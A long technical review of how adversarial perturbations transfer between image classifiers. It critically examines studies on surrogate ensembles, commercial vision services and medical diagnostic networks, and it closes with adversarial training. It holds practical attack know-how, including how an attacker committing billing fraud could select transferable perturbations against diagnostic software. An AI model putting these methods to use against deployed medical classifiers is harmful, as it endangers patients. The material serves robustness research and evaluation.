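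The third explanation is that models trained for the same task rely on the same predictive patterns. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) attributes this explanation to Ilyas and colleagues, who showed that perturbations can act as features. An experiment by Tramèr and colleagues supports it with a perturbation computed from the data alone, without any model's gradient. They subtracted the average image of a 7 from the average image of a 3 and shifted each digit towards the other class along this difference, with an L2 norm of 4. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from almost 100% to 76% for a convolutional one.

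### Where the explanations differ

The explanations overlap, because shared patterns would also align the gradients and bring the boundaries together. They lead to different expectations in three situations.

**Swapping the surrogate and the victim.** *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) cites earlier work in which swapping the surrogate and the victim changed the attack's success rate. The angle between the two models' gradients and the distance between their decision boundaries probably don't fully explain this, because both stay the same after the swap. Demontis and colleagues' account allows for the change because it includes the size of the victim's gradient and the variability of the surrogate's loss.

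**Choosing a surrogate.** The attacker should copy the victim as closely as possible if similarity matters most, but a simple surrogate may work better, even against a complex victim, if a stable loss matters more. In the digit experiments, simple surrogates were better on average.

If attacks transfer because models rely on the same patterns, they shouldn't transfer between two accurate, vulnerable models that rely on different ones. Tramèr and colleagues first trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered the images, giving two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7, and retrained both models. A linear model can't use this clue because neither pixel reveals the class by itself, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values. Small perturbations still fooled each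 retrained model, but those made for one model didn't fool the other.

This shows that attacks don't always transfer between two models, even when both are accurate and easy to attack directly. It doesn't show whether transfer depends on shared patterns or on gradient alignment, because the two models' gradients also differed. Models trained on the same data may still use different patterns. In the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, plain iterative attacks computed on a ResNet-50 fooled the vision transformer ViT on only 7.5% of images, but succeeded nearly five times as often on VGG-16. Architecture seems to influence which of the available patterns a network learns.

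### Why several surrogates help

Suppose each model's gradient has length 1 and consists of a part that all the models share and a part peculiar to that model, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. If the cosine between any two models' gradients is 0.1, the average gradient of n surrogates has a cosine with the victim's gradient of

0.1 / √(0.1 + 0.9/n)

The cosine similarity between the surrogates' average gradient and the victim's gradient is 0.10 with one surrogate, 0.18 with four and 0.26 with 20. It rises because averaging keeps the part of the gradient that all the models share, while the parts specific to each surrogate increasingly cancel. It would not exceed 0.32 with any number of surrogates, because the victim's gradient also has a part specific to that model.

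An attacker can average the surrogates' losses, gradients or logits. Averaging losses gives the same attack as averaging gradients, unless the attacker rescales each gradient first, because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients. Averaging logits can produce a different image, even with two classes. Suppose one surrogate for a two-class diagnosis still favours the true class by a logit gap of 4, and the attack has already fooled another, which has a gap of −2. Averaging their cross-entropy losses gives almost all the weight to the fooled surrogate, just as summing losses on a chest X-ray gives more weight to the findings that the network already misses. Averaging their logits gives a combined gap of 1 and weights both surrogates equally. A weakness of averaging logits is that a surrogate with unusually large logits can dominate the others.

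Every extra surrogate costs time and memory, so most attacks use fewer than five. Yang and colleagues avoid this limit by drawing a few surrogates at random from a large pool at each step. They used 20 pretrained ImageNet networks, a budget of 16 grey levels and ten steps, and averaged the logits. All 1,000 test images were ones that every network had classified correctly. The table gives the average success rate on eight victims, four of them hardened:

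| Optimiser | Same four surrogates | Four redrawn at each step | All 20 at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 72.6% | 88.4% | 93.2% |
| Variance tuning | 85.9% | 91.9% | 96.4% |
| PGN | 92.9% | 95.9% | 97.6% |

Redrawing the surrogates at each step gave most of the benefit of using all 20, with a fifth of the computation. Drawing four of the 20 at random at each of ten steps reaches about 18 different networks on average, so the attack uses almost the whole pool. A smaller experiment on the four hardened victims isolates the effect. With three fixed surrogates, the attack succeeded on 30.8% of images. Adding a fourth to the pool while still using three per step raised this to 35.1%, and using all four at every step gave 35.2%.

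The gain from redrawing is 16 percentage points with momentum but only 3 with PGN. Redrawing and PGN both reduce overfitting to particular surrogates, so an attacker who already uses one gains less from adding the other.

### How much depends on chance

Training starts from random weights, so the same code and data produce a slightly different network each time. Katzir and Elovici measured how much this affects transfer. They trained one surrogate and 100 victims with the same architecture and data, so that only the starting weights differed. They computed 100 perturbations for each test image and tested every perturbation on all 100 victims.

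On handwritten digits, a perturbation fooled 8% of the victim models on average. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with VGG-19 networks, the average was 36%, and 23% gave the same wrong class as the surrogate. Hardly any perturbation fooled every victim.

Attacks with identical settings on two CIFAR-10 surrogates, trained from different starting weights, had the same outcome, success or failure, in 80% of cases. Most of this agreement came from perturbations that fooled no victim model. Without those, agreement fell to 27%. The experiment shows that retraining can change the outcome, but two surrogates are too few to measure how widely success rates vary between surrogates.

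Katzir and Elovici conclude that nobody can predict in practice whether a given perturbation will transfer, and that transfer is therefore a minor threat when failure has serious consequences for the attacker. Their example is a person trying to get past airport face recognition, for whom even an 80% chance of success is too low.

Their own figures suggest that transfer is more predictable than this. On CIFAR-10, the share of victims that each perturbation fooled averaged 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 0.48, which would occur only if every perturbation fooled either all the victims or none. Most perturbations must therefore have fooled nearly all or nearly none. An attacker who knew the architecture and the training data could train a few copies of the victim, try each perturbation on them, and keep the ones that work.

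Some images are also easier to attack than others. On the digits, the standard deviation was 0.18 across all perturbations but only 0.02 among perturbations of the same image. An attacker who can choose among images can look for the easier ones.

Katzir and Elovici's choice of attack probably made transfer look rarer and less reliable than it has to be. They used a version of HopSkipJump, which searches along the surrogate's decision boundary and leaves the image barely across it, as does an attack that stops at the first misclassification.

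How much a failed attack matters also depends on the attacker. A failed perturbation usually leaves the software's diagnosis of a scan unchanged, and someone committing billing fraud may have hundreds of scans to try. Such an attacker cares far more about the average success rate than about any single image.

### Transfer to commercial vision services

Mao and colleagues tested laboratory findings on services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu in 2022. They combined surrogates, training methods and attack algorithms in 180 ways and attacked 200 photographs per task with each. One task was to recognise objects from ten classes, and the other to classify faces as male or female. Averaged over the settings with ResNet surrogates, the services misclassified between 6.4% (Alibaba) and 23.2% (Google) of the attacked objects. Several rules from earlier studies did not hold:

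| Laboratory rule | Result on the services |
|---|---|
| Simpler surrogates transfer better | True for faces, but not for objects |
| VGG surrogates transfer best | No family of networks was best overall |
| A larger change per pixel helps most | Success followed the L2 norm much more closely |
| A larger logit gap on the surrogate helps | The gap between probabilities predicted success better |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Services reported the surrogate's wrong class for 3% to 10% of images |

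The first result doesn't directly contradict Demontis and colleagues, who varied regularisation and measured the stability of the loss, while Mao and colleagues varied the number of layers. For objects, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers transferred about equally well. Among VGG surrogates, the 16-layer network raised the misclassification rate by 7.8 percentage points over the 11-layer one, while those with 13 and 19 layers made no difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that a surrogate needs the right depth, but the isolated peak at 16 layers could also come from one lucky training run. Retraining each network several times would show which explanation is correct.

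The misclassification rate correlated more strongly with the L2 norm (above 0.8) than with the largest change to any pixel (at most 0.41). Mao and colleagues then added random noise of +0.1 or −0.1 to every pixel, redrawing it up to 1,000 times until it fooled the surrogate. Between 16.5% (Amazon) and 39.1% (Google) of the noisy images fooled the services, although the attack used no gradients.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, noise of this size changes every pixel by about 25 grey levels, which is easy to see. The experiment apparently included no comparison with noise that had not been tested on a surrogate, so the errors may come from poorer image quality rather than transfer. The misclassification rate also includes any mistakes the services would have made on the clean photographs.

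For objects, pretraining surrogates on the whole of ImageNet lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 percentage points but raised the share of images that received the surrogate's wrong class by 2.0 points. Similarity alone does not easily explain this result, because both figures should have risen if pretraining simply made the surrogate more like the victim. For faces, pretraining increased both kinds of error, men classified as women and women as men.

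These surrogate settings all mattered less than the choice of service and the attack algorithm. In the object task, the service explained 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates and the algorithm another 24.3%. Pretraining and the way the surrogate's training images were prepared added 1.1%. The analysis left out the surrogate's architecture, so it doesn't show how much that choice matters.

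### Estimating transfer without the victim

Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can't measure gradient alignment without the victim's gradient. But the attacker can retrain a surrogate on different samples to see how stable its loss is. A more direct check of transfer is to compute the attack on some surrogates and test it on others.

Such a check is more reliable the more closely those other models resemble the victim. Katzir and Elovici tested perturbations from a convolutional digit-recognition network on 100 other convolutional networks and on 100 random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The perturbations fooled 8% of the networks but 74% of the forests. The correlation between a perturbation's success on the networks and its success on the forests was only 0.24.

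A developer or hospital with access to the victim model can test it with any surrogate, but doesn't know which one an attacker would use. Cox and Bunzel (November 2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testing every possible surrogate is infeasible and propose choosing a small set by using centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare networks. The tester passes the same images through two networks and records, for each network, how similar its internal responses to the two images in every pair are. CKA measures how well the two sets of similarities match, on a scale from 0 to 1.

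The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the CKA score between the victim and each candidate surrogate.
2. Choose at least one similar surrogate, with a score of about 0.55 or more, and at least one dissimilar one, with a score of about 0.35 or less.
3. Compute attacks on the chosen surrogates, preferably five or more, and apply them to the victim.
4. Estimate the overall risk from the results with a regression.

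The two thresholds come from earlier work in which most pairs of convolutional networks scored between 0.32 and 0.57, so they mark the extremes of the usual range. Including dissimilar surrogates should reveal weaknesses that a set of near copies would not.

Cox and Bunzel report no experiments and don't specify the regression, so their proposal remains a plan for choosing test surrogates. CKA also compares networks' responses to images, not their gradients. Two networks can respond alike to clean scans and still differ in which changes to a scan would alter their answers.

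A single risk figure would also require an estimate of how likely an attacker is to have a similar model, which CKA scores do not measure. If attacks from similar surrogates succeed on 60% of scans and attacks from dissimilar ones on 10%, the risk to the hospital lies anywhere between the two, depending on that likelihood.

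## Transfer and direct attacks compared on medical images

Few medical studies have attacked the same victim model both directly and by transfer. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) did so in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* for three yes-or-no diagnoses: diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs, collapsed lung on chest X-rays and melanoma on skin photographs. Each victim was a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on medical images. For the transfer attacks, they trained a second network with the same architecture and computed the perturbations on it. Both attacks used 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02. The paper doesn't give the pixel scale, so ε was probably either 2.6 or 5.1 grey levels.

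The table gives the victim's accuracy, with the AUC in brackets:

| Images | Clean | Direct attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% (0.910) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.01% (0.002) |
| Chest X-ray | 94.9% (0.937) | 0.00% (0.000) | 15.1% (0.014) |
| Skin | 87.6% (0.858) | 0.00% (0.000) | 37.9% (0.071) |

With earlier errors excluded, the transfer attack succeeded on almost every retinal photograph but on only 56.7% of the skin photographs.

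The skin result looks much worse by AUC than by accuracy. An AUC of 0.071 means that a harmless lesion outscored a melanoma in about 93% of pairs, yet the network still classified 37.9% of the images correctly. This is possible because accuracy depends on a threshold. If the attack lowers a melanoma's score from 0.9 to 0.2 and raises a mole's from 0.1 to 0.4, their order reverses, but a network with a threshold of 0.5 still classifies the mole correctly. The transferred perturbations mostly pushed scores in the intended direction, but often not far enough to cross the threshold.

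The two attacks also affected the networks' confidence differently. The direct attack raised average confidence to 100% for all three diagnoses. Under the transfer attack, it was between 90.9% and 92.6%, compared with 90.4% to 96.1% on clean images. A hospital that monitored for unusually high average confidence might notice the direct attack but would probably miss the transferred one.

### Shared pre-training

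The surrogate and the victim in these experiments were both ResNet-50s initialised with ImageNet weights. According to Bortsova and colleagues, the earlier medical transfer studies all assumed that the attacker also had the victim's training data. Their own study varied these advantages for the attacker.

The study used Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease, 14 chest X-ray findings, and cancer in lymph node tissue. Some networks started from ImageNet weights and others from random ones. All the attacks were transfer attacks, so the study has no direct-attack results for comparison. The table gives the victim networks' AUC at ε = 0.02, about 2.6 grey levels, averaged over FGSM, PGD and the two architectures. All the networks in the table were trained on the same medical images.

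| Architectures | Victim's start | Surrogate's start | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | Random | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Same | ImageNet | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
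| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Random | ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Different | ImageNet | Random | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

On retinal photographs, an attack transferred between two pre-trained networks of the same architecture reduced the AUC to 0.00, so a direct attack could not have done better. Pre-training mattered more than architecture here. Attacks transferred between pre-trained networks of different architectures reduced the AUC to 0.24, but those between randomly initialised networks of the same architecture reduced it only to 0.44.

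The pre-trained retinal victim models were vulnerable to attacks from surrogates pre-trained in the same way, but not to transfer attacks in general. When the surrogate had the same architecture but was randomly initialised, the victims kept an AUC of 0.80, or 85% of their clean value.

The chest X-ray results are less clear-cut. Attacks again transferred better between pre-trained networks than between randomly initialised ones. But when the architectures differed, pre-trained victims also scored lower than random ones against randomly initialised surrogates (0.59 against 0.64), which a match in pre-training can't explain. On tissue slides, attacks transferred better between randomly initialised networks. Within one architecture, the victim scored 0.61 after the attack when both networks were pre-trained and 0.41 when both were randomly initialised.

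Bortsova and colleagues suggest two reasons why pre-training can help transfer. Networks of the same architecture begin with identical weights, so they may learn similar features, and pre-trained networks may also keep some of what they learned from ImageNet. Pre-training also helped transfer between different architectures, which can't share weights, so identical weights can't be the whole explanation.

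In support of the second reason, they point out that transfer rose most where pre-training had most improved the diagnosis. Pre-training raised the clean AUC by 0.08 on retinas and 0.03 on chest X-rays, but did not raise it on tissue. This pattern covers only three collections, and a later experiment with smaller training sets does not fit it. In that experiment, pre-training slightly lowered the clean AUC on tissue but still made the victims easier to attack. Fine-tuning the surrogate and the victim from two independently pre-trained copies of one architecture would help to separate the two reasons.

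### Shared medical images

Bortsova and colleagues tested the effect of shared training data by splitting each collection in half by patient. Each half held roughly 39,000 retinal photographs, 43,000 chest X-rays or 147,000 tissue patches. They trained the victim on one half and the surrogate on the same half, the other half, or 50% of the other half. All these networks started from random weights.

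| Architectures | Surrogate's training images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | The victim's | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Separate, same number | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same | Separate, half as many | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | The victim's | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Separate, same number | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
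| Different | Separate, half as many | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

On retinal photographs, separate training images raised the victim's AUC under attack by 0.12 and a different architecture raised it by 0.11. Both together raised it by 0.22, so the effects were roughly additive. On tissue slides, either difference alone weakened the attack most of the way. Separate images raised the AUC by 0.26, a different architecture by 0.30, and both together by 0.33. On chest X-rays, an attacker with a different architecture gained almost nothing from having the victim's training images.

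Training the surrogate on separate images still favours the attacker, because both halves come from the same collection. A real outsider might have to use images from other hospitals, scanners and patient groups. The experiment doesn't measure how much further that would weaken the attack.

In a second experiment, the victims trained on only a tenth of their half of the data (3,906 retinal photographs, 3,989 chest X-rays or 14,892 tissue patches), to represent a developer with a small private collection. The surrogates trained on the whole of the other half and were initialised the same way as their victims.

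| Images | Victim's start | Clean | Same architecture | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Retina | Random | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chest X-ray | ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Chest X-ray | Random | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Tissue | ImageNet | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Tissue | Random | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The attacks barely affected the randomly initialised victim models. This is weak evidence of robustness for the retinal network, which performed poorly even before the attacks, with an AUC of 0.61. The evidence is better for the tissue network, whose clean AUC of 0.81 fell by only 0.03.

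An attacker with none of the pre-trained retinal network's medical training images still reduced its AUC from 0.88 to 0.13, so keeping those images private did little to protect it. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical systems consider avoiding pre-training if performance doesn't suffer significantly. Here the loss would be large, because the network without pre-training had an AUC of only 0.61 on clean images.

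### One step or twenty

Bortsova and colleagues also compared FGSM with 20 steps of PGD at six budgets, using randomly initialised networks that had trained on the same images. The table gives the victims' AUC at four of them:

| Images and attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, FGSM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Retina, PGD | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
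| Chest X-ray, FGSM | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Chest X-ray, PGD | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Tissue, FGSM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Tissue, PGD | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

On retinal photographs, single-step FGSM transferred better than PGD at every budget, most clearly at the smallest. This agrees with the results on everyday photographs, where FGSM also transferred better than plain iteration. On chest X-rays, PGD overtook FGSM as the budget grew.

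At ε = 0.02, shuffled FGSM and PGD noise both left the retinal AUC at 0.85, so image damage doesn't explain FGSM's advantage at that budget. Image damage matters more at larger budgets. At ε = 0.06, shuffled FGSM noise lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.73, while shuffled PGD noise lowered it only to 0.84.

FGSM's perturbations were probably also larger within the same ε, since PGD falls short of the limit wherever a gradient changes sign. With PGD's steps of 0.01 and ε = 0.02, a pixel whose gradient had a random sign at each step would end up on average 60% of the way to the limit, though real gradients are less erratic. Bortsova and colleagues attribute PGD's higher SSIM to its optimising the size of the perturbation, but the update rule they give contains no term for size.

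The averages almost certainly combine random pairs with the same architecture and random pairs with different ones, because they match the midpoint between the earlier results for the two groups. PGD might have done relatively better on the pairs with the same architecture, and the averages would hide this.

Bortsova and colleagues conclude from these experiments that medical systems may not be very easy to attack by transfer, because the perturbations became visible before they became highly effective. This fits their results for randomly initialised networks but not for pre-trained retinal networks, whose AUC fell to 0.00 at a budget they described as almost imperceptible on retinal photographs.

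### One perturbation for many images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a pattern that the attacker computes once and adds to every image. Hirano and colleagues tested universal perturbations on medical classifiers in 2021, and the *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* lists universal attacks from 2021 and 2022 on X-rays, skin photographs, retinal photographs and OCT scans. Most of the listed attacks are direct.

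An attacker can apply a universal perturbation to scans they haven't seen, but they usually need a set of medical images to compute it. Work from 2022 removed that need by computing the perturbation from natural images. The pre-training results suggest that this should work best against medical networks that keep features from ImageNet, because everyday photographs should reveal some of the changes those networks are sensitive to. A network trained from random weights should be harder to attack this way.

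A single pattern may more easily add something that looks like disease than hide lesions whose position and shape vary between patients. This could explain why the query-based universal attacks of 2021 worked better when they targeted the most serious diagnosis than when they targeted the harmless class.

Finlayson and colleagues tested a visible kind of universal attack, the adversarial patch. They optimised a small picture over the whole training set, at random positions, sizes and angles, until pasting it onto an image produced the wrong diagnosis. As a control, they pasted in a patch from the real image that the network had assigned most confidently to the wrong class. These were the victims' accuracies, with the AUC in brackets:

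| Images | Clean | Control patch | Direct patch | Transferred patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% (0.910) | 78.5% (0.828) | 0.3% (0.000) | 3.9% (0.000) |
| Chest X-ray | 94.9% (0.937) | 92.1% (0.539) | 0.00% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) |
| Skin | 87.6% (0.858) | 67.5% (0.482) | 0.00% (0.000) | 1.37% (0.000) |

On skin photographs, the transferred patch reduced accuracy to 1.37%, compared with 37.9% for the transferred invisible perturbation. The comparison is uneven because the patch is plainly visible and can change the pixels it covers by any amount. In the control, covering part of a chest X-ray without any optimisation also severely reduced the AUC, to 0.539, although accuracy hardly changed.

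A third approach is to train a generator, a network that turns each new image into a perturbation without computing further gradients. Xu and colleagues trained generators directly against three victim classifiers, using the victims' own outputs. They give the perturbation limit as 7, presumably in grey levels. Under this limit, accuracy on new images fell from 87.5% to 30.1% for melanoma and from 89.0% to 29.5% for diabetic eye disease. Accuracy under attack was similar on the training images (31.1% and 37.7%), so the attacks generalised to unseen patients.

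The melanoma network's AUC was then 0.539, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the ranking is almost random, accuracy can fall to 30% only if the network assigns most images to the rarer class. The generator had apparently learned to push nearly all images towards one diagnosis, as a universal perturbation might.

On chest X-rays, a generator with a limit of 11 reduced accuracy from 86.5% to 39.5% but the AUC only from 0.807 to 0.748. It pushed many scores across their thresholds but largely preserved their order. Four steps of PGD at ε = 4/255 reduced accuracy less, to 45.5%, but reduced the AUC much more, to 0.308.

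### A table that may or may not show transfer

Xu and colleagues' PGD attacks on the melanoma and retinal networks were plainly direct. One step at ε = 2/255 reduced accuracy to 10.8% and 19.0%, and four steps at 4/255 reduced both to 0%. A further table gives results for five other melanoma networks under the four-step attack:

| Network | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Original melanoma network | 87.50% | 0.00% |
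| VGG-19 | 83.38% | 52.79% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.64% | 36.15% |
| ResNet-101 | 84.43% | 25.33% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.49% | 15.30% |
| Inception-v3 | 82.32% | 15.83% |

Xu and colleagues don't specify which network supplied the gradients. If they attacked each network directly, the results support their conclusion that larger networks are less robust, at least among the three ResNets. If they computed one set of attacked images on the original network and reused it, the results measure transfer, and the differences may only reflect how similar each network is to the original. Each network would then have still correctly classified between 18% and 63% of the images it originally got right. The figures aren't evidence for either claim until someone repeats the attack with a known surrogate.

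### Attacking only the lesion

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, designed an attack specifically to transfer between medical networks. It works in three stages:

1. A segmentation network outlines the lesion, and the attack may change only the pixels inside the outline.
2. A generator produces the perturbation. Its loss combines the usual cross-entropy with a term that rewards moving the surrogate's attention away from the features that most support the true class.
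3. A further term penalises changes to the image's texture, which the attack measures by comparing each pixel with its eight neighbours.

The second term is meant to help transfer, on the theory that different networks rely on similar parts of the lesion. Restricting the attack to the lesion works against this aim because the perturbation can no longer use gradients elsewhere in the image. Ma and colleagues found that some medical networks respond to large areas with no obvious relevance to the diagnosis, so excluding those areas could be a considerable disadvantage.

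Li and colleagues tested LatAtk on four ImageNet-trained networks with new final layers (VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet and Inception-v3), using skin lesion images from HAM10000 and retinal photographs from APTOS 2019. LatAtk succeeded on an average of 90.3% of retinal images when the networks classified them into five grades. The average was 92.6% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 86.3% with DenseNet, the latter about two percentage points below PGD. When they merged the classes into two, the average was 89.0% on retinal photographs but only 37.4% on skin lesions.

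These averages appear to include attacks in which the surrogate was also the victim, so they overstate transfer. The success rate also includes images that the victim misclassified before the attack, because the definition only requires that the surrogate classified the clean image correctly. A larger problem is that the paper gives the perturbation budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, these equal about 2.6 and 25.5 grey levels, so the change could be nearly invisible or obvious.

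The comparison attacks also look weak. In most tests, FGSM succeeded on less than 25% of images, whereas a single step of one grey level or less reduced the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' retinal network to 1.15%. The number of classes and the training differed, but the gap is so wide that it is hard to tell whether LatAtk is unusually strong or the other attacks were poorly tuned. Li and colleagues trained the segmentation stage on 2,594 outlined skin lesions but describe no equivalent training for the retina, so it is unclear what this stage isolates in retinal images.

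### 3,500 configurations, but no trained diagnosis

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, posted April 2026) is the largest recent comparison. It tests seven attacks at five budgets, from 2/255 to 32/255, on four medical image collections and seven networks, of which four are convolutional and three are vision transformers. Each network served as the surrogate for attacks on every network in its own family, including itself, which gives 2,240 configurations for the convolutional networks and 1,260 for the transformers.

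Curl and colleagues' main finding is that attack success hardly depends on perturbation size. Over a 16-fold range of perturbation budgets, transfer attacks succeeded 75.5% to 79.0% of the time on convolutional networks and 91.4% to 92.8% of the time on transformers. They conclude that success rate and perturbation size measure different things, and that testers should report both.

Reporting both is sensible, but the flat curve probably has a simpler cause. Curl and colleagues used networks with ImageNet weights "without fine-tuning", so the networks had never learned to tell a melanoma from a mole. Each network either still had 1,000 outputs for everyday objects or had a new final layer with random weights. In both cases it should misclassify most medical images before any attack. Random guessing among five, seven or nine classes is wrong 80%, 86% or 89% of the time.

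The study counts every image misclassified after the attack as a success and reports no clean accuracy. If a network misclassifies 75% of clean images, its success rate starts at 75% with no perturbation at all. Several details of the results fit this explanation:

- All six attacks other than the ensemble had almost the same transfer rate, between 80.5% and 81.4%. On photographs, variance tuning transferred nearly three times as well as plain iteration.
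- The victim mattered and the surrogate hardly did. Inception-v3 misclassified 81.2% to 82.4% of images whichever other network supplied the gradients, and ResNet-50 misclassified 72.0% to 73.5%.
- On CheXpert, transformers had a 100% success rate under both direct and transfer attack, averaged over every budget. The likeliest reason is that they had classified none of the clean images correctly.

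Curl and colleagues attribute the CheXpert result to the dataset's multiple findings per film. They recommend the ensemble attack because it transferred best, at 92.3% compared with 93.4% for direct attacks. But their ensemble combines the gradients of all the models in a family, apparently including the victim model, so both figures would measure direct attacks.

The reported averages are consistent with this reading. If the ensemble always contains the whole family, it produces the same images whichever network counts as the surrogate, so the direct and transfer success rates can differ only because their averages weight the families differently. Transformers make up three of the seven direct pairs but only six of the 18 transfer pairs. If average success were 100% on transformers and 88.45% on convolutional networks, the overall averages would be 93.4% for direct attacks and 92.3% for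 transfer, which match the reported figures.

Direct and transfer attacks can still be compared despite these problems, because the same networks are the victims in both settings and their clean errors affect both success rates equally. Direct attacks on the convolutional networks succeeded on 93.1% to 94.1% of images, at least 14 percentage points more than transfer attacks. These figures support the claim that direct attacks change more answers, but not conclusions about how well attacks transfer between trained medical classifiers or about the effect of the budget. Curl and colleagues have posted their code on the Open Science Framework, so measuring the success rate at ε = 0 would be a simple way to test this explanation.

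### From a convolutional network to a transformer

Curl and colleagues transferred attacks only within each family of networks, but the 2026 malaria study by Hasan and colleagues includes a transfer between families. Attacks computed on the convolutional MobileNetV3 at ε = 0.1, about 25.5 grey levels, left the transformer Swin-Tiny with 82% accuracy. Direct attacks with ε less than a third as large reduced MobileNetV3 and a compressed Swin-Tiny to 0% accuracy.

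The source of the gradients therefore mattered more than the size of the perturbation. This agrees with the benchmark on photographs, where plain iterative attacks computed on a ResNet-50 rarely caused a vision transformer to misclassify images.

This result comes from one pair of networks, tested in one direction on one two-class task. The attack was basic PGD, without the techniques that most improve transfer on photographs, such as variance tuning and a search for flat regions of the loss. The 82% could therefore overstate how well Swin-Tiny would withstand a stronger attack.

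### Direct and transferred results side by side

Only Finlayson and colleagues used the same victim models, images, algorithm and budget for both attacks. In the malaria comparison, the transfer attack had a larger budget, so the results probably understate the direct attack's advantage. The rows from Bortsova and colleagues can be compared with one another to see what helps transfer, but not with the accuracies in the other rows. In the table, "levels" means grey levels, and all figures are accuracies unless marked otherwise.

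| Study and images | Surrogate | Budget | Clean | Direct | Transferred | What can be compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues, retina | Same architecture, pre-trained | 0.02, scale not given | 91.0% | 0.00% | 0.01% | Direct with transferred |
| Same study, chest X-ray | As above | As above | 94.9% | 0.00% | 15.1% | Direct with transferred |
| Same study, skin | As above | As above | 87.6% | 0.00% | 37.9% | Direct with transferred |
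| Bortsova and colleagues, retina | Same architecture, both pre-trained | 2.6 levels | AUC 0.94 | – | AUC 0.00 | Rows of this study |
| Same study, retina | Different architecture, both pre-trained | 2.6 levels | AUC 0.94 | – | AUC 0.24 | Rows of this study |
| Same study, retina | Same architecture, both random | 2.6 levels | AUC 0.86 | – | AUC 0.44 | Rows of this study |
| Same study, tissue | Same architecture, both pre-trained | 2.6 levels | AUC 0.87 | – | AUC 0.61 | Rows of this study |
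| Same study, tissue | Same architecture, both random | 2.6 levels | AUC 0.87 | – | AUC 0.41 | Rows of this study |
| Xu and colleagues, five further melanoma networks | Not given | 4/255 | 82–85% | 15–53%, if direct | 15–53%, if transferred | Nothing, until the surrogate is known |
| Li and colleagues, retina, five grades | Four pre-trained networks | 0.01 or 0.1 | Not given here | 90.3% success, both kinds combined | See direct | Nothing outside the study |
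| Curl and colleagues, convolutional networks | Same family, not fine-tuned | 2/255 to 32/255 | Not reported | 93–94% success | 76–79% success | Only that direct exceeds transferred |
| Hasan and colleagues, malaria, Swin-Tiny | MobileNetV3 | 7.7 levels direct, 25.5 transferred | Not given here | 0% | 82% | Direct with transferred, at unequal budgets |

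## Transfer to hardened models

The medical classifiers attacked in the transfer experiments so far had no defence. A developer can harden a classifier by training it on attacked images, by cleaning each image before classification, or by checking images and rejecting suspicious ones. Any of these defences can stop an attack that was not designed to counter it, so testing only with such attacks overstates the protection.

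### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum with an ordinary direct attack. For each batch of training images, it runs PGD against the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, which keep their true labels. With ten PGD steps, each weight update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

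Adversarial training in effect penalises the sum of the absolute pixel gradients, because the most a small perturbation can raise the loss is proportional to that sum.

Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean images somewhat. Suppose a faint texture is on average one grey level brighter in diseased scans than in healthy ones. An ordinary network can use this difference to classify scans more accurately. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to two grey levels can make the texture in a diseased scan one level darker than in a healthy scan. A network trained against such attacks classifies attacked scans more accurately if it ignores the texture, but it then loses the accuracy that the texture provided on clean scans.

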